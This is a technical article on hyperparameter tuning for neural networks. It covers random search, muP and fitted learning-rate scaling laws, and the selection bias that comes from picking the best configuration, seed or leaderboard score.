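The first few trials usually bring most of the improvement. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, explained why by training 1,024 random configurations of each of three networks: a small language model, a larger one fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and an image classifier. Near the best configuration, the average loss was shaped like a quadratic bowl, and the random seed added noise. The bowl covered 44%, 57% and 34% of the three search spaces, so random search usually landed in it within the first few trials.

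The shape of the bowl determines how quickly random search improves. Let $\varepsilon$ be the gap between a configuration's loss and the best possible loss, and let $\gamma$ be the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions in which the loss changes noticeably. In a quadratic bowl, the gap grows with the square of the distance from the bottom. Configurations with a gap below $\varepsilon$ therefore lie within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in each of the $\gamma$ directions, and together they fill a share of the space proportional to $\varepsilon^{\gamma/2}$. The best of $k$ random trials typically falls in about the best $1/k$ of the space. Setting the two shares equal gives

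$$\varepsilon_k \propto k^{-2/\gamma}$$

Lourie and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ at 1 for the sentence model, which had five hyperparameters, and at 2 for image classifiers with seven. These estimates agree well with Bergstra and Bengio's range of one to four. When $\gamma$ is 2, halving the gap takes twice as many trials. If 10 trials leave a gap of 1 percentage point in the error rate, 20 trials leave 0.5, 40 leave 0.25 and 80 leave about 0.13, so the last 40 trials lower the error rate by only an eighth of a point. When $\gamma$ is 4, each halving takes four times as many trials.

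When Lourie and colleagues retrained good configurations of the image classifier with different seeds, the error rate had a standard deviation of about 0.12 points. Once the remaining possible improvement is that small, a search that runs each configuration only once can't reliably identify a better one.

Larger models may be easier to tune. In a follow-up, *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured the share of random configurations of a language model that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. The share rose from 7.9% with 4 million parameters to 28.1% with 134 million. By the same calculation as before, a 95% chance of drawing at least one such configuration takes 37 trials for the smaller model and 10 for the larger. The effective number of hyperparameters also fell towards one as the models grew.

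These models are still tiny by current standards, and the trend depends on the network's design. Lourie and colleagues also tested an older design of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, that places its normalisation layers differently. Larger models with this design were only slightly easier to tune, and many configurations still ended at a clearly worse loss.

Some purposes also need more than a roughly good configuration. The same researchers tried to predict the loss of larger models from small ones. With 16 configurations per model size, they could not see a reliable trend. With 64, the trend was clear but imprecise, and they needed 256 to predict the loss accurately.

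### Settings that interact

Tuning one hyperparameter at a time takes even less compute, but it can fail when hyperparameters interact, as learning rate and weight decay do in AdamW. Each step shrinks the weights in proportion to the product of the two, so someone who doubles the learning rate may need to halve the weight decay to keep the shrinkage the same.

Suppose the best learning rate is 0.004 and the best weight decay is 0.025. Let $x$ be the number of doublings by which the learning rate exceeds its best value, and $y$ the same for weight decay, with negative numbers for halvings. An invented but plausible formula for the extra loss is

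$$0.01\,(x+y)^2 + 0.001\,(x-y)^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong product of the two settings. The second, ten times weaker, penalises a wrong balance between them. This is a quadratic bowl like the ones Lourie and colleagues found, stretched into a diagonal valley. The extra loss for nine configurations is:

| | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.002 | Learning rate 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
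| **Weight decay 0.1** | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.044 |
| **Weight decay 0.05** | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| **Weight decay 0.025** | 0.044 | 0.011 | 0 |

Someone starts with a copied configuration, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1. They try both higher learning rates, then return to 0.001 and try both lower weight decays. All four changes give a worse loss, so after five trials the copied configuration looks best, even though doubling the learning rate and halving the weight decay together would remove three quarters of the extra loss. The stepwise search that Kim, Kotha and colleagues used would stop at the same point, because no single change helps. Four more trials would complete the grid of nine and find the best configuration.

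Finer steps help, but progress is still slow. Even if the person could find the exact best learning rate for the current weight decay, then the exact best weight decay for that learning rate, each round would remove only about a third of the remaining distance to the best configuration. The valley's diagonal direction doesn't particularly affect random search, whose chance of success depends on how much of the space is good.

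Batch size causes similar problems. According to the *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook*, changing it means retuning most other hyperparameters, especially the learning rate and regularisation settings such as weight decay. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 examples cuts the number of steps per epoch to a quarter. If the learning rate stays the same, the weights may not move far enough in the same number of epochs, and the larger batch can look worse than it would with a higher learning rate.

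Mahadik and colleagues found in their DPO experiments that, for the three largest models, the best configurations on the two datasets differed in both learning rate and $\beta$. They recommend searching these two hyperparameters together. Google similarly advises using early experiments to find which hyperparameters interact most, then retuning those together and holding constant the ones that make little difference. Tuning one interacting pair together takes nine trials if each hyperparameter has three values.

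## Tuning a small model and carrying the settings to a large one

Even nine trials of the 7-billion-parameter model would cost about $1 million. Developers of large models therefore tune a proxy model, which is smaller or trains for less time, and use the results to choose settings for the full-size run. Copying the values unchanged often fails, because the best learning rate depends on the size of the network and the length of training. Developers can either rescale parts of the network so that the best learning rate stays the same as the network grows, or fit a formula that predicts how it changes.

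### Why the best learning rate drifts

The width of a network is the number of units in each layer. In a hidden layer of width $n$, each unit computes a weighted sum of the $n$ outputs of the layer below:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Before training, the weights are random, so the positive and negative terms largely cancel. The standard initialisation draws each weight with variance $1/n$, which keeps $h$ at about the same size at any width.

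Training upsets this balance. For a single training example, the gradient for $w_i$ is $x_i$ times a number that all the unit's weights share. On its first step, Adam (the optimizer that AdamW extends) ignores the size of each gradient and moves every weight up or down by almost exactly the learning rate $\eta$. Weights with positive inputs move one way and weights with negative inputs the other, so every term pushes $h$ in the same direction:

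$$|\Delta h| = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i| \approx \eta\, n\, \bar{x}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average size of an input. Nothing cancels, so the change grows in proportion to the width. If the inputs have an average size of 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, one step changes $h$ by 2.56 at width 256 and by 82 at width 8,192. To get the same change in the wider layer, the learning rate has to be 32 times lower:

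$$0.01 \times \frac{256}{8{,}192} = 0.0003125$$

In real training, the examples in a batch push the weights in different directions, so the changes line up less exactly, but still much better than random weights do.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, measured how the best learning rate changed with width in small CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with plain gradient descent. It moved by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. The best learning rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest one or made its training diverge, meaning that the loss grew out of control.

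### How muP holds it still

Dividing the whole network's learning rate by 32 would fix the hidden layers but needlessly make the embedding layer learn 32 times more slowly. The embedding layer is a table that holds a list of numbers for each token. Looking up an entry involves no sum over the width, so at a given learning rate, one step changes the entry by the same amount in a narrow network and a wide one.

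The maximal update parametrization, or muP, avoids this by giving each type of layer its own rule. Yang and Hu had derived it in earlier theoretical work for plain gradient descent, and *Tensor Programs V* extended it to Adam. Going from width 256 to width 8,192, with a learning rate of 0.01 everywhere in the narrow network, the rules give:

| Part of the network | Spread of the starting weights | Learning rate at width 8,192 |
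|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer and biases | Unchanged | 0.01 |
| Hidden layers | Divided by √32, about 5.7 | 0.0003125 |
| Output layer | Divided by 32 | 0.0003125 |

The standard initialisation would divide the output layer's starting weights by only 5.7. muP makes them smaller because training soon aligns the hidden units with the output weights, and then the terms summed to produce each output stop cancelling too. In a transformer, muP also changes attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others. Each comparison is a sum over $d$ terms, which muP divides by $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt{d}$.

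To use muP for tuning, a developer sets up the large model with these rules, tunes a narrow version of it, and copies the best values to the large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues call this muTransfer. The developer chooses one base learning rate, here 0.01, and the rules turn it into a value for each layer. muTransfer covers the learning rate and its schedule, momentum, and the size of the starting weights. It doesn't cover weight decay or other hyperparameters that mainly prevent overfitting, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. It therefore wouldn't account for the rise in the best weight decay that Kim, Kotha and colleagues found in larger models.

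The small model must be large enough, and trained for long enough, for its best settings to carry over to the large one. In experiments by Yang, Hu and colleagues, settings for language models generally transferred once the small model had a width of about 256, four layers and 5,000 training steps. Settings transferred between networks of different depth only with one of the two common placements of the normalisation layers.

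### The 2022 demonstration

In one test, Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter translation model both directly and through a proxy a quarter as wide. The same amount of compute allowed either five trials of the full model or 64 of the proxy. Over 25 repeats of each search, the median translation score was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with the proxy. Direct tuning was also less reliable, with a quarter of its searches ending at 33.62 or below, compared with 35.27 or below for the proxy. Training diverged when the researchers copied settings from the narrow model without muP.

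The best-known test used a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yang, Hu and colleagues made a 40-million-parameter proxy by reducing the model's width from 4,096 to 256 and keeping the number of layers. A random search on the proxy used about 7% as much compute as training the large model. With the resulting settings, the large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. On their set of benchmarks, it performed comparably to the published 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model.

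The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tuning. The rerun mistakenly used a different way of encoding token positions, which the group discovered only after finishing the experiments. The muTransfer model also kept diverging in 16-bit arithmetic, so the group trained it in more precise 32-bit arithmetic, while the rerun used 16-bit. Better tuning probably explains some of the gain, but how much is unknown. Still, a search on a model 168 times smaller produced settings that worked at full size, where direct tuning was infeasible.

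### Fitting a formula to many small runs

The rival method leaves the network alone. It finds the best learning rate at several small sizes, fits a formula to the results, and extrapolates. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, did this on the largest scale so far published, training 3,700 language models in nearly a million GPU-hours. For each combination of model size and amount of data, they tried a grid of learning rates and batch sizes and recorded the best pair. On logarithmic axes the best values lay close to straight lines, and fitting those lines gave the formulas they call the Step Law:

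$$\eta = 1.79\, N^{-0.713} D^{0.307} \qquad B = 0.58\, D^{0.571}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters outside the embedding layer, $D$ the number of training tokens, $\eta$ the peak learning rate and $B$ the batch size in tokens. Larger models need a lower learning rate, and more data calls for a higher one together with larger batches. (One sentence in the paper has the best learning rate rising with model size, which looks like a slip, since the fitted exponent is negative.)

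For a model with $10^9$ parameters and $10^{11}$ tokens, the formulas give

$$\eta = 1.79 \times 10^{-6.417} \times 10^{3.377} \approx 0.0016$$

$$B = 0.58 \times 10^{6.281} \approx 1.1 \text{ million tokens}$$

Li, Zheng and colleagues had kept this case out of the fit to use as a test. They trained 120 models of this size with different learning rates and batch sizes, and the loss at the predicted point was within 0.09% of the lowest they found. The settings predicted by several earlier formulas gave losses up to 0.95% above the lowest. Some of that gap is due to a difference in schedule. Most of the earlier work let the learning rate fall to a tenth of its peak by the end of training, whereas Li, Zheng and colleagues always ended at the same very low value, which makes a higher peak work better.

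The formulas also held for other network shapes and training data. Six differently shaped networks with 430 million parameters had their best settings in the same narrow region, and on three other mixtures of training text, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.25% of the lowest. Because the loss is nearly flat around the best settings, a somewhat inaccurate prediction raises it only slightly.

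A million GPU-hours is enough for about 17 training runs of the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, so a study like this is worthwhile only if other people can reuse the result. For that model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, the Step Law gives a learning rate of 0.0010 and a batch of 6.1 million tokens. But this extrapolates well beyond the main fit, since the model is seven times larger than any included there and uses 20 times as much data.

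### Depth, batch size and length of training

The original muP rules correct only for width, but a full-size run usually also has more layers, larger batches and far more data than the proxy run. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) combines rules for all four.

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a deeper network adds more terms. To compensate, the rule for depth scales down each layer's output, multiplying it by a quarter if the network has four times as many layers, for example. Theory also allows a milder correction, a half in this example, combined with lower learning rates in the hidden layers. Earlier work had found that the milder version transferred badly, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that both versions worked.

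For batch size and training length, they treat training as a random walk with a drift and choose settings that keep the walk similar when the steps change. If the batch size grows by a factor $m_B$ and the number of tokens by $m_D$, the rule multiplies the learning rate by

$$\sqrt{\frac{m_B}{m_D}}$$

and does the same to AdamW's weight decay. Suppose the network of width 8,192 also trains on 16 times as many tokens as the proxy, with the same batch size. The hidden-layer learning rate then falls by another factor of four, from 0.0003125 to about 0.000078. If the batch size grows 16-fold as well, it stays at 0.0003125. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues changed the batch size or the training length without a correction, the best learning rate moved.

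With these rules, they tuned a 50-million-parameter model and carried the settings to a run with about 600 times as much compute. They also tried giving 13 types of component their own learning rates, weight decay, starting weights and other settings. On the small model, the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss as the component-level settings. At the larger scale, the component-level settings still worked without retuning, but their advantage shrank to a factor of 1.32. Small changes to the settings could make training diverge. Random search repeatedly ran into this problem, and searching close to settings that already worked was more efficient.

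### The two methods on the same models

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared fitting and muTransfer directly in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* They used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Most of the largest open models now work this way.

To fit the formula, the researchers trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, with six or seven learning rates each. To save compute, they stopped these runs at about 120 billion tokens and extrapolated the loss curves. For muTransfer, they tuned the learning rate and starting weights of 2-billion-parameter proxy models, then applied rules for width, depth, weight decay and training length. The rule for training length came from Mlodozeniec and colleagues. They then used each method's settings to train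 models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens.

The fitted formula gave better results at both sizes. After a final phase of training on better data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in English, compared with 42.2% for the muTransfer model. On a similar test in Chinese, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%. With only one pair of models at each size, run-to-run noise could explain some of the difference, but the fitted model was also ahead through most of training.

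Zhou and colleagues think newer network designs have made muP less necessary. Under standard settings, the internal quantities that muP limits did not grow out of control in their wider models. When they left a normalisation step inside attention out of the calculation, the uncontrolled growth described in *Tensor Programs V* came back. That step was uncommon in 2022. They also searched for separate learning rates for four groups of parameters and found almost no benefit over a single rate.

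This result seems to conflict with the 1.32-fold speed-up that Mlodozeniec and colleagues got from tuning components separately. But their search covered many settings besides the learning rate, so both results could be right.

The formulas also differ in how the learning rate changes with the amount of training data. In the fit by Zhou and colleagues, the best learning rate is proportional to $N^{-0.22} D^{-0.35}$, so doubling the number of tokens lowers it by 22%. Under the Step Law, the same change raises it by 24%. Much of the difference probably comes from batch size, which Zhou and colleagues kept fixed but which grows as $D^{0.571}$ in the Step Law. By the square-root rule, this growth would raise the learning rate as $D^{0.29}$, close to the observed $D^{0.307}$. Without that effect, the Step Law's learning rate would be almost constant as data increases, whereas Zhou and colleagues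 found that it falls. The remaining difference may come from the schedules, since Zhou and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up, while Li, Zheng and colleagues lowered it gradually. Anyone who uses a learning rate from one of these formulas therefore also needs its batch-size rule and schedule.

### The embedding layer

The theory behind muP assumes that the network's width is huge compared with the number of training steps, and that weight changes line up fully with their inputs. Real training violates both assumptions, yet learning rates still transfer well. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) investigated why in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*.

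The standard settings in this comparison already divided every learning rate by the width. muP differed from them in four ways: the learning rates of the embedding layer, the learning rates of the normalisation layers, the starting weights of the output layer, and the scaling of attention. The experiment tested all 16 combinations of these changes on language models with widths from 128 to 2,048. Adopting only muP's learning rate for the embedding layer was enough to make the standard settings transfer about as well as full muP. Removing that change from full muP brought back the problems of the standard settings.

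Kalra and Barkeshli judged transfer by how well a smooth formula described the loss, how much a wrong learning rate raised the loss as the width grew, and what loss each set of rules would eventually reach. Standard settings did nearly as well as muP on the last two measures, but training was erratic near the best learning rate, which made the loss about three times harder to predict by Kalra and Barkeshli's error measure. The cause was the embedding layer, which learned too slowly, whereas instability usually comes from learning too fast. The later layers did not make up for it. Slowing the embedding layer partway through a muP run raised the final loss by 0.1 to 0.2, with the largest increase when the slowdown came early.

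This suggests that someone who doesn't want to rewrite a network in muP could make a much smaller change and lower the learning rate as width increases in every layer except the embedding layer. The evidence comes from models of up to about 1 billion parameters, with one seed per configuration and a fixed number of layers. Zhou and colleagues saw little gain from a separate embedding learning rate, but they tested it on models no more than three times as wide as their narrowest. Kalra and Barkeshli covered a 16-fold range of widths, which gives a scaling error more room to build up.

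### Extrapolating too far

A straight line on logarithmic axes may fit the best learning rates from small runs but predict the wrong one for a large run. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 22 million to 707 million parameters on 5 billion to 100 billion tokens. The best learning rates followed straight lines over short ranges but bent upwards at larger scales, so extrapolating from small runs gave values that were too low.

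Their explanation involves the length of each layer's weight vector, which measures the overall size of the layer's weights. Because of normalisation layers, doubling all the weights of a typical layer leaves the network's output unchanged, so only the vector's direction matters. A step of the same size turns a long vector less than a short one. In AdamW training, the length gradually settles towards an equilibrium, more slowly when the learning rate is low. A somewhat higher learning rate shortens this phase, which is why the best value ends up above the line. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured how far each step turned the weights, which they call the effective learning rate, the best values stayed much closer to a straight line.

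They calculated that, for the largest model trained on 100 billion tokens, extrapolating the ordinary learning rate from shorter runs gave a value so low that the model would need 17% more training to reach the best loss. With the effective learning rate, it would need 1.2% more. Those shorter runs used 13% of the compute of a full-size sweep. When they used 38%, the extra training fell to 1.2% for the ordinary learning rate and 0.7% for the effective one, because the extrapolation covered a much shorter distance.

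Formulas can also fail for models smaller than those they were fitted to. The smallest model in the Step Law's fit had 59 million parameters. In *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026) tested it on models with 0.25 million to 2 million parameters, a size researchers use to study how networks work inside. The Step Law's learning rate was too high in all 25 combinations of model size and data in their main analysis, typically by a factor of four. For a model with 1 million parameters and 134 million tokens, it gave 0.030, but the best value was about 0.0084. In their first round of experiments, following the Step Law typically raised the loss by 3.6%, compared with 0.09% in the original test.

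A power law of the same general form, with new constants, fitted the small models well. The best batch size again depended on the amount of data and not on the size of the model, though it grew much faster with data than in the Step Law. Romanyukov and colleagues also used simple children's stories, a tiny vocabulary and a different warm-up, so model size may not be the only cause of the mismatch. The range between 2 million and 59 million parameters is still untested, apart from two checks at 5 million, where the formula was again two to three times too high. Going from the Step Law's largest model to one with 100 billion parameters is a similar jump upward, and nobody has checked the formula there.

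Kim, Lee and colleagues combined the two methods to set the learning rate for a 155-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. They used muP to carry the rate across widths and a fitted line to extrapolate it to longer training. On mixture-of-experts models with 0.6 billion to 31 billion parameters, the best learning rate under muP stayed the same as the models grew wider and gained experts. They then trained a proxy a quarter as wide as the final model for about 500 billion tokens, at five learning rates, and tracked how the best rate fell as training went on. The proxy runs together used about 1% as much compute as the final run.

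The weak point in Kim, Lee and colleagues' method is the line they used to predict the learning rate. They fitted it to results between 255 billion and 502 billion tokens, slightly less than a doubling, and extended it 20-fold to get a learning rate of 0.000385. The line fitted those results well, but a slowly bending curve also looks straight over such a short range. If the upward bend that Yang, Zhang and colleagues found applies here, 0.000385 was too low. It may not apply, since Kim, Lee and colleagues used a newer optimizer, Muon, instead of AdamW.

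### When the large run happens only once

Both methods assume that settings rank in the same order on the proxy and the full-size model, after the rules or the formula have adjusted them. If a base learning rate of 0.01 beats 0.02 on the small model, it should also beat 0.02 on the large one when both are rescaled. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues call it a puzzle that this works so often. The proxy has to be wide enough that the ranking has stopped changing, but its loss must still be far from the large model's, or there would be no reason to train the large model. They had no theory for why the ranking should stabilize at a much smaller width than the loss.

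If the learning rate is much too high, the failure is obvious because the loss jumps or training diverges, as happened when Yang, Hu and colleagues copied settings without muP. A problem can also appear only at full size, as in their GPT-3 run, where the trouble with 16-bit arithmetic had not shown up in the proxy.

A learning rate that is too low is much harder to detect than one that is too high, because training still runs smoothly and produces a good model, just not as good as it could have been. Kim, Lee and colleagues cite competitive benchmark scores and a loss curve without spikes as evidence for their predicted learning rate. Those results make it unlikely that the rate was far too high, but a rate half the best value could easily have produced an equally smooth curve. Without a second full-size run, there is nothing to compare the results with. Poorly scaled settings can also distort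 comparisons between optimizers if they hurt one optimizer more than the other.

Before the large run starts, developers can measure how much the network's internal signals change over the first few training steps at several widths. Under muP, these changes should be about the same size at every width. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that a small error in a published rule for one of AdamW's settings made their network fail this check. Developers can also train networks of several widths with the same base settings and compare the loss curves. Under muP, a wider network should do at least as well at every point in training. Yang, Hu and colleagues confirmed this for widths from 256 to 32,768, apart from a brief stretch that they attributed to noise. These checks catch errors in the scaling rules, but a correctly scaled network can still have the wrong base learning rate.

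The most direct check is to predict the best setting for a model of intermediate size and then run a sweep at that size. Li, Zheng and colleagues did this with their 1-billion-parameter model. Kim, Lee and colleagues did it with a 21-billion-parameter model trained on up to 100 billion tokens, where the best learning rate closely matched the proxy's. A success at one intermediate size can't rule out a change in the trend at larger scales, but a failure there wastes far less compute than one at full size. The check is most useful when the scale-up from the proxy to the intermediate run is about the same ratio as the scale-up from there to the full run. For Kim, Lee and colleagues, that would have meant checking the predicted trend at over 2 trillion tokens.

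During the large run, the developer can compare its loss with a forecast from the smaller ones. To reveal a poor setting, the forecast has to come from smaller models that were each well tuned. Kim, Kotha and colleagues saw this kind of warning when they kept weight decay fixed and their larger models stopped improving consistently. A forecast from the same run can be accurate even if the settings are poor. Zhou and colleagues used the first 120 billion tokens of a 4-billion-parameter run to predict its loss at 500 billion, and got 2.066 when the actual value was 2.070, but the prediction would have been just as accurate with a poor learning rate. A single large run that misses its forecast by a little is harder to interpret, because the data, a bug or the forecast itself could be at fault. The loss curve alone would not reveal a shortfall like the 17% that Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured,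 which in a $100 million run would take another $17 million of training to make up.

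## Why the best of many scores is too high

Any hyperparameter search produces noisy scores, and the researcher keeps the configuration with the highest one. That score is usually higher than the model's true accuracy, even if every score is an unbiased estimate. Selection bias is the expected difference between the two.

### Picking the maximum also picks the luck

Write the score of configuration $i$ as

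$$\hat{p}_i = p_i + e_i$$

where $p_i$ is its true accuracy and $e_i$ is noise that averages zero. Suppose all $n$ configurations are equally good. The $p_i$ are then identical, so the highest score belongs to the configuration with the largest $e_i$. Auctions have the same problem, as *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes: if an item is worth the same to every bidder, the winner is whoever overestimated it most. Economists call this the winner's curse.

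Any single score is about as likely to be too low as too high. But if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ scores is too high is $1 - (1/2)^n$ (Varma and Simon, 2006, *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*). With ten configurations, that chance is 99.9%.

To get the size of the bias, suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The expected value of the largest of $n$ independent errors is then $m_n s$, where $m_n$ depends only on $n$:

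| Configurations $n$ | Expected excess $m_n$, in units of $s$ | Rough formula $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

The rough formula comes from the tail of the normal distribution. The chance that one error exceeds $xs$ falls roughly as $e^{-x^2/2}$. The largest of $n$ errors should lie near the value that about one of them is expected to exceed, so $n e^{-x^2/2} = 1$, which gives $x = \sqrt{2 \ln n}$. This estimate is too high because the true tail is thinner than $e^{-x^2/2}$. The standard correction, used in *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes* (Ma and Tian, 2025), subtracts $(\ln \ln n + \ln 4\pi)/(2\sqrt{2 \ln n})$. At $n = 100$, it lowers the estimate from 3.03 to 2.37, which is a little too low.

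The bias grows slowly with the number of trials. Going from 10 to 100 trials adds about one $s$, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds another 0.7 $s$. The size of the test set matters far more. At 94% accuracy on 10,000 examples, $s$ is 0.24 points, so the best of 30 equally good configurations is expected to score about 0.5 points too high. At 50% accuracy on 30 questions, $s$ is 9.1 points and the excess is nearly 19, so a researcher could try 30 prompts that make no difference and report 69% for a model whose true accuracy is 50%.

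### Why the real bias is usually smaller

Those figures are close to a worst case, because they assume that the configurations make independent errors and are all equally good. In practice, networks trained on the same data tend to fail on the same examples. If a test set happens to contain many easy photographs, every configuration scores higher, which has no effect on which one wins. Only the part of the noise that differs between configurations contributes to selection bias. If the errors of any two configurations have correlation $\rho$, the expected excess becomes

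$$m_n\, s\, \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this overlap for 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. They therefore disagreed on 15% of the images instead of 38%, which makes $1-\rho$ about 0.4 and reduces the bias by over a third. With the same overlap, the 0.5 points on 10,000 examples would become 0.3. The paper also found high similarity among the models in a large random hyperparameter search on CIFAR-10.

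Real differences between configurations reduce the bias further, because a poor configuration needs a lot of luck to win. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) prove in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* that such differences never increase the bias. The noise in the winner's score is at most the largest noise in any configuration's score, and equals it only if the luckiest configuration wins.

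If the true accuracies are also normally distributed, with standard deviation $t$, a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives

$$\text{selection bias} = m_n \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}$$

Setting $t = 0$ gives the earlier result. For 30 configurations on the 30-question test, the bias falls from 19 points to 13 if the true accuracies vary as much as the noise, and to 6 if they vary three times as much. On 10,000 examples, a spread of only 1 point in true accuracy lowers the bias from 0.5 points to 0.11. The bias falls less in the later stages of a good search, because they concentrate on configurations of nearly the same quality.

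In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) ran an experiment that shows both effects. They tested a 7-billion-parameter language model with eight combinations of temperature, prompt examples and step-by-step reasoning on 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. They treated each combination's score on all 4,000 questions as its true score. They then drew 64 of the questions at random, picked the combination that scored best on those, and repeated this 20,000 times.

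A score on 64 questions had a standard error of about 6.0 points, so the highest score among eight equally good settings with independent errors would be 8.5 points too high on average. Because the settings shared many errors, the largest of the eight errors averaged only 5.2 points. The settings also differed in true accuracy, so the one with the largest error didn't always score highest, and the selected setting's score was about 3.5 points above its true accuracy. Of those points, 3.1 were the gap between that score and the best setting's true accuracy, and the other 0.4 arose because the selected setting was sometimes not the best.

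Scoring every configuration on the same questions is therefore much better than splitting the questions among them. When each configuration got its own eight questions, for the same total of 64, the winning score averaged 18.9 points above the best configuration's true accuracy, compared with 3.1 points when all configurations shared the same questions.

The normal approximation also fails for very accurate models on very small tests, because a score can't exceed 100%. In three groups of classifiers that were all over 95% accurate, with eight separate examples each, it predicted an excess of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the actual excess was 2.1 to 2.4.

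Public leaderboards have the same bias, with competing models in place of configurations. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this bias for 14 language-model benchmarks. They drew random samples of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After adjusting for sample size, they estimated that the top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. The excess was largest for a benchmark with 50 tasks and 81 models, and smallest for one with 988 tasks.

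On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-engineering tasks, the estimated excess was 0.90 points for the two leaders, tied at 79.2%. For 173 equally good models with independent errors, the simple formula gives an excess of about 4.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.90 points.

Xu and colleagues checked their correction by ranking the models on half the tasks and rescoring the winner on the other half. Across the benchmarks, the average gap between the two scores was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The gap is larger than on the full leaderboards partly because scores on half the tasks are noisier than scores on all of them.

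Selection can mislead even with a single trial if a researcher keeps a change only when it improves the score. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 0.2 points and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The change will still appear to help about 16% of the time. In those cases, it appears to add 0.1 points on average, which overstates its true effect by 0.3 points.

### Seeds alone are enough

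A search can find a higher score even if nothing it varies affects the quality of the method. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 random seeds. The mean accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and individual runs ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard noted that computer vision researchers would widely have considered this 1.82-point difference significant enough to publish.

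The formula for normally distributed scores predicts this result well. The expected maximum of 10,000 draws is about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, which here is an accuracy of 90.9%. On ImageNet, Picard trained a network from pretrained weights with 50 different seeds, and the accuracies had a mean of 75.48% and a standard deviation of 0.10. The formula predicts a best score of 75.70%, and the actual best was 75.69%.

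Picard had limited himself to 1,000 GPU-hours, so these networks were well short of the best accuracy of 2021. He expected better-trained networks to vary less. Jordan's more accurate CIFAR-10 program does vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.14 points, but the best of ten runs is still expected to beat the average by 0.22 points with no change to the program.

Few people deliberately try 10,000 seeds, but Picard was concerned that researchers search over them without noticing. Someone who adjusts a network fifty times gets fifty draws of the run-to-run noise, even if none of the adjustments has any effect. Peer review may then select again among thousands of submissions. Fleuret's lecture notes list reporting only the luckiest seed as a form of cheating. Bethard reviewed 85 papers on language processing and found that over half used seeds in ways he considers risky. One example is fixing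 a single seed so that others can replicate the result, even though replicating it doesn't show whether it was lucky.

Part of the best seed's lead may be real, because different seeds produce different networks, and one may be slightly more accurate on fresh data too. When Viakhirev and colleagues compared 16 seeds of one small classifier of handwritten digits, the true accuracies differed by up to 2.4 points, but most of the best seed's apparent gain was selection bias.

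### Seeds and settings on small mathematics tests

A language model's score can change a lot without any retraining, because the model samples its answers at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* tested nine models with 20 evaluation seeds each. On two mathematics tests with 30 and 40 questions, scores varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds. None of this variation reflects a better or worse model, because each model's weights stayed the same.

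Over ten seeds, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The best of ten such runs would be expected to score about 36%. Other groups had trained this model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When researchers retested nine of the resulting models, seven averaged less than 36%. Reporting only the best of ten runs would therefore have made the original model look better than most of the models meant to improve on it.

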